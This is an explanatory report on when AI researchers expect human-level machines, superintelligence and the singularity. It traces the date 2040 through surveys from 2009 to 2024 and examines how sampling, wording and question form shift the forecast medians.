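# When AI researchers expect the singularity, and how dates around 2040 enter strategic forecasts

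## What the surveys ask about: singularity, human-level machines and median dates

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to predict or follow. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and inventors have predicted dates for it since the 1960s. Dates also come from polls of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers on when they expect machines to match or surpass people. Journalists often report the answer as "around 2040", and the date also appears in planning documents for competition between great powers.

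Few of these polls mention a singularity. Most ask when machines will be able to do the work people do, and record each answer as a probability that this will happen by a given year. A reader who sees the date 2040 in a newspaper or defence paper therefore needs to know which event it refers to and what probability the original forecast gave.

### The singularity in its original statements

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that someone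 would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he named several routes besides a thinking computer, including large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" decades earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's singularity required greater-than-human intellect, so a machine that only equalled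 people would not have met his description.

The singularity date that popular writing repeats most, around 2045, comes from the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. He published the forecast in 2005 and keeps to it in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. By the singularity he means a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence many millions of times. He expects human-level AI sixteen years earlier, with a program passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in text as a person would, by 2029. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 argument by AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, explains the gap. Kurzweil thought the changes of the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity. In the mid-2040s, he estimated, the computing capacity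 produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

So the three best-known writers on the singularity were dating three different things. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. There is also a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose machines of human level need two years to double their own speed, then one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Chalmers notes that physics forbids the infinity, and Kurzweil says he uses the word "singularity" only as a metaphor.

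### Human-level machines and other milestones

Most of the events that forecasters date are less dramatic than any of these. The following table defines the terms as they are used in the rest of this report.

| Term | What has to be true on the date |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in a poll of 2012–13 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
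| HLMI, in the AI Impacts surveys | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | People could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI performs at about human level across a wide range of tasks |
| Transformative AI | AI has as large an effect on society as the agricultural or industrial revolution |
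| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field |
| Technological singularity | Self-improving machine intelligence changes the world too fast for people to predict or follow |

The two meanings of HLMI set very different thresholds. A machine could match the typical worker in most jobs, such as accounting or translation, long before any machine beat every specialist at every task for less money. Survey respondents expected FAOL much later than HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, gives the medians from a single 2023 survey as 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

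Specialists confuse these terms too. At one point Sarma and colleagues pair the 2023 result with the 2012–13 wording of HLMI. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the survey question concerns what would be feasible, whether or not any employer adopts it.

AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance on most economically valuable work. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* uses a stricter definition, a system that does almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Some other researchers compare AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, while others look for a system that sets and pursues its own goals, or one that can automate AI research. A date for AGI is not very informative unless the forecaster specifies which definition it uses.

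Even forecasts that define ability in the same way can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, from the moment when people use it widely and the moment when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster than electrical wiring, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past intervals will hold.

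### From human level to a singularity

Human-level machines by 2040 would mean a singularity by 2040 only if machines improved fast enough after reaching human level. Chalmers set out the missing steps as premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and if that happens, there will soon be superintelligence. He suggested defining superintelligence as AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He stipulated that "soon" meant "within decades" at each step, but allowed that "within years" would not be unreasonable.

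On the cautious reading, if human-level machines arrive in 2040, superintelligence could follow in 2045 or in 2080. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100.

Some pollsters have asked researchers about the further claim separately. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, an article from a firm that writes about AI for businesses, reports that respondents to the 2012–13 poll gave a median 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of HLMI, and a 75 percent chance within thirty years. If HLMI arrived in 2040, that would mean a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2042 and a 75 percent chance by 2070. These respondents, whose answers also produced the 2040 date, generally did not expect the explosion to follow HLMI immediately.

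Why might it follow slowly, or not at all? The most recent full treatment is by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, so that each generation adds to the research workforce. Four kinds of friction work against the loop:

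- Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data, and both may run short.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Some processes simply take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

Much of the argument depends on the first of these, which economists express as a single number, the returns to research effort, *r*. A simple model shows why *r* = 1 is the dividing line. In it, E is all the research effort to date, and the efficiency of AI software is proportional to Eʳ. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the effort they add each year is proportional to their efficiency, and so to Eʳ. The percentage growth rate of E is then proportional to Eʳ divided by E, or Eʳ⁻¹. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. The rate rises as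 effort accumulates if *r* is greater than 1, and falls if *r* is less than 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, and progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. Those are large assumptions, and the estimates come from limited data and simplified models. The evidence is also mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. Chan and colleagues conclude that gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though the newest systems are probably getting close to it.

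Their account also implies that an explosion could begin before HLMI in the AI Impacts sense, while machines still failed at many ordinary tasks. AI research may well be automated before most other jobs, because it is digital work with clear measures of success and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it. A survey date for HLMI is therefore not an earliest date for the singularity, which could come before or after HLMI.

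*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. They broadly agreed that AI systems would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would progress from assistants to autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged about what would happen after that. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure opinion across the field, but they give a reason to doubt that researchers who agree about human-level machines would also agree about a singularity.

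### What a median date means

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that HLMI will exist by 2027 and a 50 percent chance that it will exist by 2047. Her median date is 2047, which means she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. It is therefore wrong to say she "predicts HLMI in 2047".

She has 40 percentage points to distribute over the twenty years between 2027 and 2047. If she distributes them evenly, each year, including 2047, gets 2 percent, so the headline presents a 2 percent chance as a prediction. Her forecast would also be hard to refute if HLMI appeared in 2031 or had not appeared by 2060, because she called neither outcome unlikely.

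A median also doesn't show the shape of the forecast. A second forecaster might give 1 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2047 and 99 percent by 2060. The two forecasters have the same median but differ on most other dates. A government deciding what to have ready by 2027 would care whether the chance by then was 10 percent or 1 percent, and the median doesn't show which. The year that a survey publishes is even further removed from any one person's forecast, because it combines the answers of hundreds or thousands of people.

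### A poll that used the word

For its own poll, Emerj interviewed 32 researchers with PhDs in the AI field and asked them about the singularity by name, which is rare. Emerj described it as a hypothetical future event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. Of those who answered, 45 percent chose a date before 2060, 34 percent chose a later one, and 21 percent thought it would likely never happen. The most popular bracket was 2036 to 2060, with 24 percent, followed by "likely never."

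The sample is very small. The published percentages do not fit 32 answers but fit 29 exactly, with 13 people choosing a date before 2060, ten a later date and six never. Each answer accounts for more than three percentage points, and the most popular bracket beat "likely never" by seven votes to six. Even if the 29 had been a random sample of the profession, the true share expecting a singularity before 2060 could be anywhere from about 28 to 62 percent. Nothing suggests that the sample was random. Emerj does not explain how it recruited the respondents or how many others declined, and it concedes that people who expect a singularity soon may have been more willing to reply.

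The poll, for what it is worth, does not yield a date around 2040. With "never" counted as the latest answer, the median of the 29 answers falls between 2060 and 2100. Without the six "never" answers, it falls before 2060.

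## Where the date 2040 comes from: the polls of 2009 to 2013

The figure of 2040 comes mainly from a questionnaire that two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports 170 answers. The median year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of existing was 2040. Two smaller polls came before this one, and the earlier of them also produced the date 2040, but for a different event.

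### The polls of 2009 and 2011

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a Washington conference for researchers who want to build AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the respondents as eleven academics (six of them PhD students), researchers from companies and independent organisations, an administrator and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. The respondents gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing human intelligence.

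The median best guess for when a machine would pass the Turing test was 2040. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the medians for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance were 2020 and 2075. When some participants asked which version of the test to consider, the organisers recommended the one-hour conversation over the five-minute one, because a chatbot might pass the shorter one by trickery. The poll's 2040 date was therefore for a machine that could converse convincingly as a person. The median was 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for the Nobel milestone, although respondents disagreed about the order. One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine posing as a person has to hide its superior abilities. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) draws the modest conclusion that people should seriously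 consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term.

Two years later Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms for *Machine Intelligence Survey* from about 41 percent of the participants at a conference on machine intelligence. They asked when a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2150 for 90 percent. Answers for the 50 percent date ran from 2030 to 3050, with the middle half between 2040 and 2080. Two respondents implied that no one would ever build such a machine. Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt".

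### Who received the 2012–13 questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample, and approached four groups:

- 88 people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most of them did theoretical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- 111 participants in two Oxford conferences of December 2012, one on AGI and one on its impacts and risks. Most did technical work, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence.
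- About 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- The 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one questionnaire but counted the answer once for every group the person belonged to, so the 170 answers may come from slightly fewer than 170 people. Of those who named a discipline, 107 were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers.

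The questionnaire avoided "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and other terms that might associate it with a particular camp. It defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had been clearer about "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. The two readings could lead to dates years apart, since a few common occupations employ a large share of the workforce.

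Before giving dates, respondents chose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. This was partly meant to make them think about what HLMI would take. Then they had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and say by what year they would "see a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability for such HLMI to exist". For each probability they could select any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". A war between great powers would presumably count as a major disruption, so the dates are for a world without one.

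### The answers

The table gives the median year for each probability, with the mean year for the 50 percent question in the last column.

| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
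| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All groups together | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

Only the AGI group had a median of 2040; the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. But the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, more than any other, and the median for all groups together was also 2040. The abstract's "around 2040-2050" is a better summary than 2040 alone because it covers all four medians.

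Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed in 2011 that people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The year 2040 is therefore less precise than it looks, because if many answers are exactly 2040 or 2050 and few fall in between, a small change in who takes part can move the median by a decade.

The single year 2040 spread more widely than the range. Bostrom reported the pooled medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to the book, repeats them. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* wrongly gives them as the answers of the most cited authors, whose median was 2050 rather than 2040. Someone apparently copied the wrong row.

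Müller and Bostrom overstated the result in their closing discussion, where they described a view among experts that AI would probably reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50. The respondents had given dates for HLMI, which is a less demanding standard. They also said there that they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They knew that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away no matter when they are made, and in 2012 the year 2040 was 28 years away.

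### Why the mean is 2081

For the same question, the mean is 41 years later than the median. Respondents could choose years from 2012 to 5000, and some chose dates centuries away. If one of the roughly 163 people who gave a year for the 50 percent chance had changed her answer from 2050 to 3000, the mean would have risen by almost six years (950 ÷ 163 ≈ 5.8). The median would have stayed the same because her answer was already in the later half.

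The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical respondent thought. The mean depends heavily on a handful of people and on the arbitrary limit of 5000, and it can't include anyone who answered "never".

Seven people ticked "never" for the 50 percent chance and 28 for the 90 percent chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, and apparently out of their medians too, although a median can count "never" as the latest possible answer. Including the seven would make little difference to the 50 percent date, since the middle of the list would shift by only three or four places. Including the 28 would shift the middle by about fourteen places, so the published 90 percent date of 2075 is probably too early for the group as a whole.

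### From HLMI to superintelligence

The next question asked respondents how likely it was, assuming HLMI existed, that machines would "greatly" surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The pooled medians were 10 and 75 percent, the figures Emerj reported. The abstract summarizes these answers by stating that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI.

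That describes the AGI group well, with medians of 15 percent for two years and 90 percent for thirty. The most cited authors were much less sure, with medians of 5 and 50 percent. The Greek researchers gave 5 and 55 percent, and the philosophy and theory group gave 10 and 60.

The groups diverge further when the two questions are combined. If HLMI arrived in 2040, the AGI group's median date, that group would give superintelligence a 90 percent chance by 2070. If it arrived in 2050, the median date of the most cited authors, they would consider superintelligence by 2080 no more likely than not. For the whole sample, a straight line between the pooled 10 and 75 percent estimates gives a crude figure: it reaches 50 percent about nineteen years after HLMI, or 2059 if HLMI came in 2040. All of these calculations assume that HLMI arrives, so none gives a proper median date for superintelligence.

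Even this question was not about a singularity, because it did not cover self-improving machines. Anyone who cites the poll for "the singularity by 2040" is applying the date of the first event to a later and larger one.

### Did the respondents already believe in the idea?

Critics have objected mostly to the sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 answers came from leading experts in AI, while 72 came from a conference for people who work on general intelligence. They might well expect early success, and they were also the most willing to reply.

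AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be optimistic. People who think a project is promising are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers may also know the most about the problem, because their work is closest to it. The polls of 2009 and 2011 can't show which effect is stronger, because they also drew on people who had chosen to attend conferences on the subject.

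*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the same pattern in a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, which obtained 164 complete responses. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences, and the difference was statistically significant.

Nonresponse may also have biased the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that even drawing up the questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". If many others declined to answer for the same reason, the published dates are too early.

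Müller and Bostrom had anticipated this. Their letter to the most cited authors urged people to respond especially if they thought the exercise futile. Afterwards they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy and theory group and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two highly cited authors put the 50 percent chance at 2025 on average, 25 years before their group's median. The third person's date was decades later than the median of the philosophy and theory group. (The paper's figures imply either 2083 or 2103, so one of them must be wrong.)

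Müller and Bostrom concluded from this that they had found no support for the worry, though they admitted that the sample was very small. It is too small to be strong evidence. The other 25 still declined, and a convinced sceptic like Dreyfus is the sort of person who would ignore a second email too.

Some sceptics did answer. About 18 percent of respondents, or some 30 people, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" in the question about research approaches. Yet only seven ticked "never" for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Perhaps some of the 30 left the dates blank, or gave a year despite their earlier answer.

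An older poll of AI researchers produced very different answers. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants used wireless devices to vote on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41 percent said more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is much harder than doing most jobs, which must explain part of the gap. But participants also voted in the hall, where sceptics would have found it harder to abstain than to ignore an emailed survey.

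Among those who answered, the AGI group's median dates were only somewhat earlier than those of the most cited authors. The gap was ten years for a 50 percent chance, two years for 10 percent and five years for 90 percent. The mean dates for a 50 percent chance were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072.

Walsh tested this more directly in early 2017 by asking other groups about HLMI, defined the same way. The median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among 200 authors from general AI conferences, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news website. Walsh remarks that the forecasts of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were closest to those of the non-experts.

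That comparison is a little unfair to a sample of mostly computer scientists, and the two surveys also differed in form. Walsh had respondents choose from a short list of dates, just after seven questions about which occupations machines could take over, whereas Müller and Bostrom allowed any year. Still, specialists outside the AGI community gave 2050 in one poll and 2061 or 2065 in the other, so 2040 looks early as a summary of what AI researchers thought at the time.

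The dispute reached a wider public in 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled Fellows of a leading AI association about superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent said it was more than 25 years away and 25 percent said never. Etzioni presented this as a refutation of Bostrom. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that the earlier poll would have predicted much the same result, because more than half of its respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level machines to become even 50 percent likely. They also quoted Bostrom's own view that the survey medians gave too little probability to later dates.

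## The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024: questions, results and the effect of wording

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, whereas Müller and Bostrom found most of their respondents through conferences and a national association. AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the 2024 survey, that date had moved to 2042. But respondents who were asked a similar question about occupations instead of tasks gave dates more than half a century later.

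### How the surveys work

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run all four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The surveys have had a large audience. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the first round was the sixteenth "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that respondents in the first two rounds had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and the number of respondents almost quadrupled. The 2024 round used the same six venues.

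*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, to keep the questionnaire short. Two of these random assignments affect the dates. One determined whether a respondent was asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. The other determined whether a respondent was asked to name years or probabilities, with half assigned to each.

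Because respondents are divided at random, each survey also tests the effect of wording. The groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the questions.

In the questionnaire, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so either milestone can be reached before employers adopt the machines.

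Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Their published dates are the years when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

### The dates from the four rounds

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
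| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates in the first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and those in the last row come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that covered the 2024 results when AI Impacts released them in September 2026. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them, excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

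Some of these numbers differ in other sources. AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, which Portfolio still uses. Corrections to the code and data later moved it to 2060. For FAOL in 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, gives the median answer for a 50 percent chance as 100 years, or 2116, whereas the averaged curve reaches 50 percent in 2136. Comparing that median with the averaged date of 2116 from 2023 would wrongly suggest that opinion had not changed in seven years, when the averaged date had moved from 2136 to 2116.

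The table leaves out the earlier part of each forecast. In the 2022 survey, the average curve for HLMI reached a 10 percent probability in 2029. In the 2023 survey, it reached that level in 2027, and the curve for FAOL reached it in 2037.

Individual forecasts ranged widely in every round, so none of the dates reflects a consensus. The large sample in 2023 made the average more precise but did not bring the forecasts closer together. Many respondents may not have realised how much they disagreed. In the preprint of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 percent answered "a lot", while 44 percent said "not much" and 46 percent "a moderate amount".

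Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds, and published it in 2022. Its median date was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts' 2061 and 2060. But AI Impacts points out that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. Because wording affects the answers so much, the agreement could be a coincidence rather than a sign of steady opinion.

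### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, the group asked about occupations gave a date 69 years later than the group asked about tasks. The two dates should be close together because, as Grace and colleagues put it, an occupation is a complex task, a set of tasks, or something closely connected with one of these. A surgeon's work, for example, consists of examining patients, deciding whether to operate, cutting, stitching, and dealing with whatever goes wrong. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of these, and the same is true of any other job. HLMI would therefore entail FAOL, or something very close to it.

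It would take an unusual view of jobs to justify a wait of 69 years, although the preprint describes the relation between tasks and occupations as debatable. A job may be more than a list of tasks, because somebody has to coordinate them and take responsibility for the result. But coordination is also a task, and respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

The two dates come from different respondents, so the inconsistency is in the group's combined answers, and no individual contradicted themselves. If the two sets of respondents had swapped questionnaires, the HLMI date would presumably still have been close to 2047 and the FAOL date close to 2116.

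The gap is also much smaller at low probabilities. The date for a 10 percent chance was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Counting from the survey, though, the occupations group expected to wait about three and a half times as long for a 10 percent chance (14 years against 4) and almost four times as long for an even chance (93 years against 24). So the FAOL forecast looks like the HLMI forecast stretched over a longer period, not shifted by a fixed delay.

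Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what caused the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions that could have contributed. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning the wording alone changed the answers.

The first is that the HLMI questions asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", as the 2012–13 poll had, and the FAOL questions did not. People in the FAOL group may therefore have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research. A rough calculation suggests that this can't account for most of the gap. The HLMI group gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047, which implies about 30 percent by 2037. The FAOL group gave 10 percent by 2037. If the two events were the same and only the assumption differed, the possibility of disruption would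 have to cut the chance from 30 percent to 10. Respondents would have to think there was at least a two-thirds chance that a disaster would halt progress within fourteen years.

The preceding questions may have mattered more. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just given 2100 for one job can't easily say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions, and may have pictured ordinary tasks rather than the hardest one when they read "every task".

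If this explanation is right, the later date might be the better one, because FAOL and HLMI both depend on the hardest case and only the FAOL group had to think about it. But the jobs that respondents named suggest another possible bias. The preprint sorts their answers into standard occupational categories, and the largest was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Science came next with 77, followed by healthcare, management and the arts. AI researchers most often chose the category that contains their own work. They know well what makes that work difficult, but people may also find it easier to imagine a machine replacing someone else.

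Another possible explanation in the preprint is that people may associate occupations with physical work and tasks with mental work. Robots have generally been harder to build than software, so this would make FAOL forecasts later. But other respondents in the same survey expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, or by 2040. Their question didn't require the machine to be cheaper than an electrician, but their answer doesn't suggest that manual work would delay automation until the next century.

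Finally, some respondents may have missed the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace their staff. This is an easy mistake, which Sarma and colleagues also made. If adoption were as slow as factory electrification, the delay would account for much of the 69 years, though probably not all.

AI Impacts could test these explanations by, for instance, giving the disruption assumption to a random half of the FAOL group or leaving out the four occupations. Its published results for 2023 don't show how much each difference contributes, because all the differences occur together. The 2024 round did not settle the matter either, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it still found the size of the gap unclear.

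Measured as a ratio, the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL have moved further apart. In 2016 the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI (120 years against 45). The ratio rose to 3.7 in 2022, 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024 (74 years against 18). The gap in years fell from 104 in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that respondents are reconciling the two answers, because both events also came closer.

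One indirect check in the survey gives limited support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in six years, for instance, would have another eighteen to go at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The support is limited because reaching human level in a single area, such as image recognition, is a lower standard than beating people at everything, and because the calculation assumes a constant pace of progress.

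The HLMI group also may not have thought through what "every task" includes. Other respondents in the same survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That puts the date at 2050, three years after the HLMI group's date for machines surpassing people at every task. The two answers are just barely compatible, because a machine could outdo every mathematician without solving problems that defeat all of them. But someone who expected the mathematics problem to take until 2050 would probably hesitate to answer 2047 for every task.

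### Naming a year or naming a probability

The other experiment varied the form of the question. Respondents given the "fixed probabilities" form estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Those given the "fixed years" form estimated how likely HLMI was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person got the same form throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

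In both forms, respondents give three points on the same curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 17 years should therefore put its chance within 20 years slightly above 50 percent. But in 2023, the respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 17 years, by 2040, while those who named probabilities did not reach 50 percent until 34 years out, in 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between the two because it combines both groups.

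The wait was therefore twice as long in one form as in the other, although the event, its definition and the kind of person answering were the same. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had shown an effect in the same direction. Grace and her co-authors do not know which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight both equally. That is reasonable, but the headline date depends on their choice. If they had used only one form, they would have announced either 2040 or 2057.

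They do not explain why the form matters so much. One possible reason is that people are reluctant to give high probabilities to an unprecedented event, so someone asked about "within 20 years" writes 20 or 30 percent because it sounds cautious. When the questionnaire gives the probability as 50 percent and asks for a year, people can only express that caution through the year they choose, and a year two decades away may already feel distant. The numbers in the questions may also influence people who have no firm opinion.

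This effect matters for the date 2040 in the earlier poll because Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, the form that produces earlier dates. In 2012, the year 2040 was 28 years away. If the other form had doubled that wait, as it did in 2023, their respondents would have given a date close to 2068. Nobody ran that version, and the effect may have been smaller among different people, but it could still have produced a date later than 2040.

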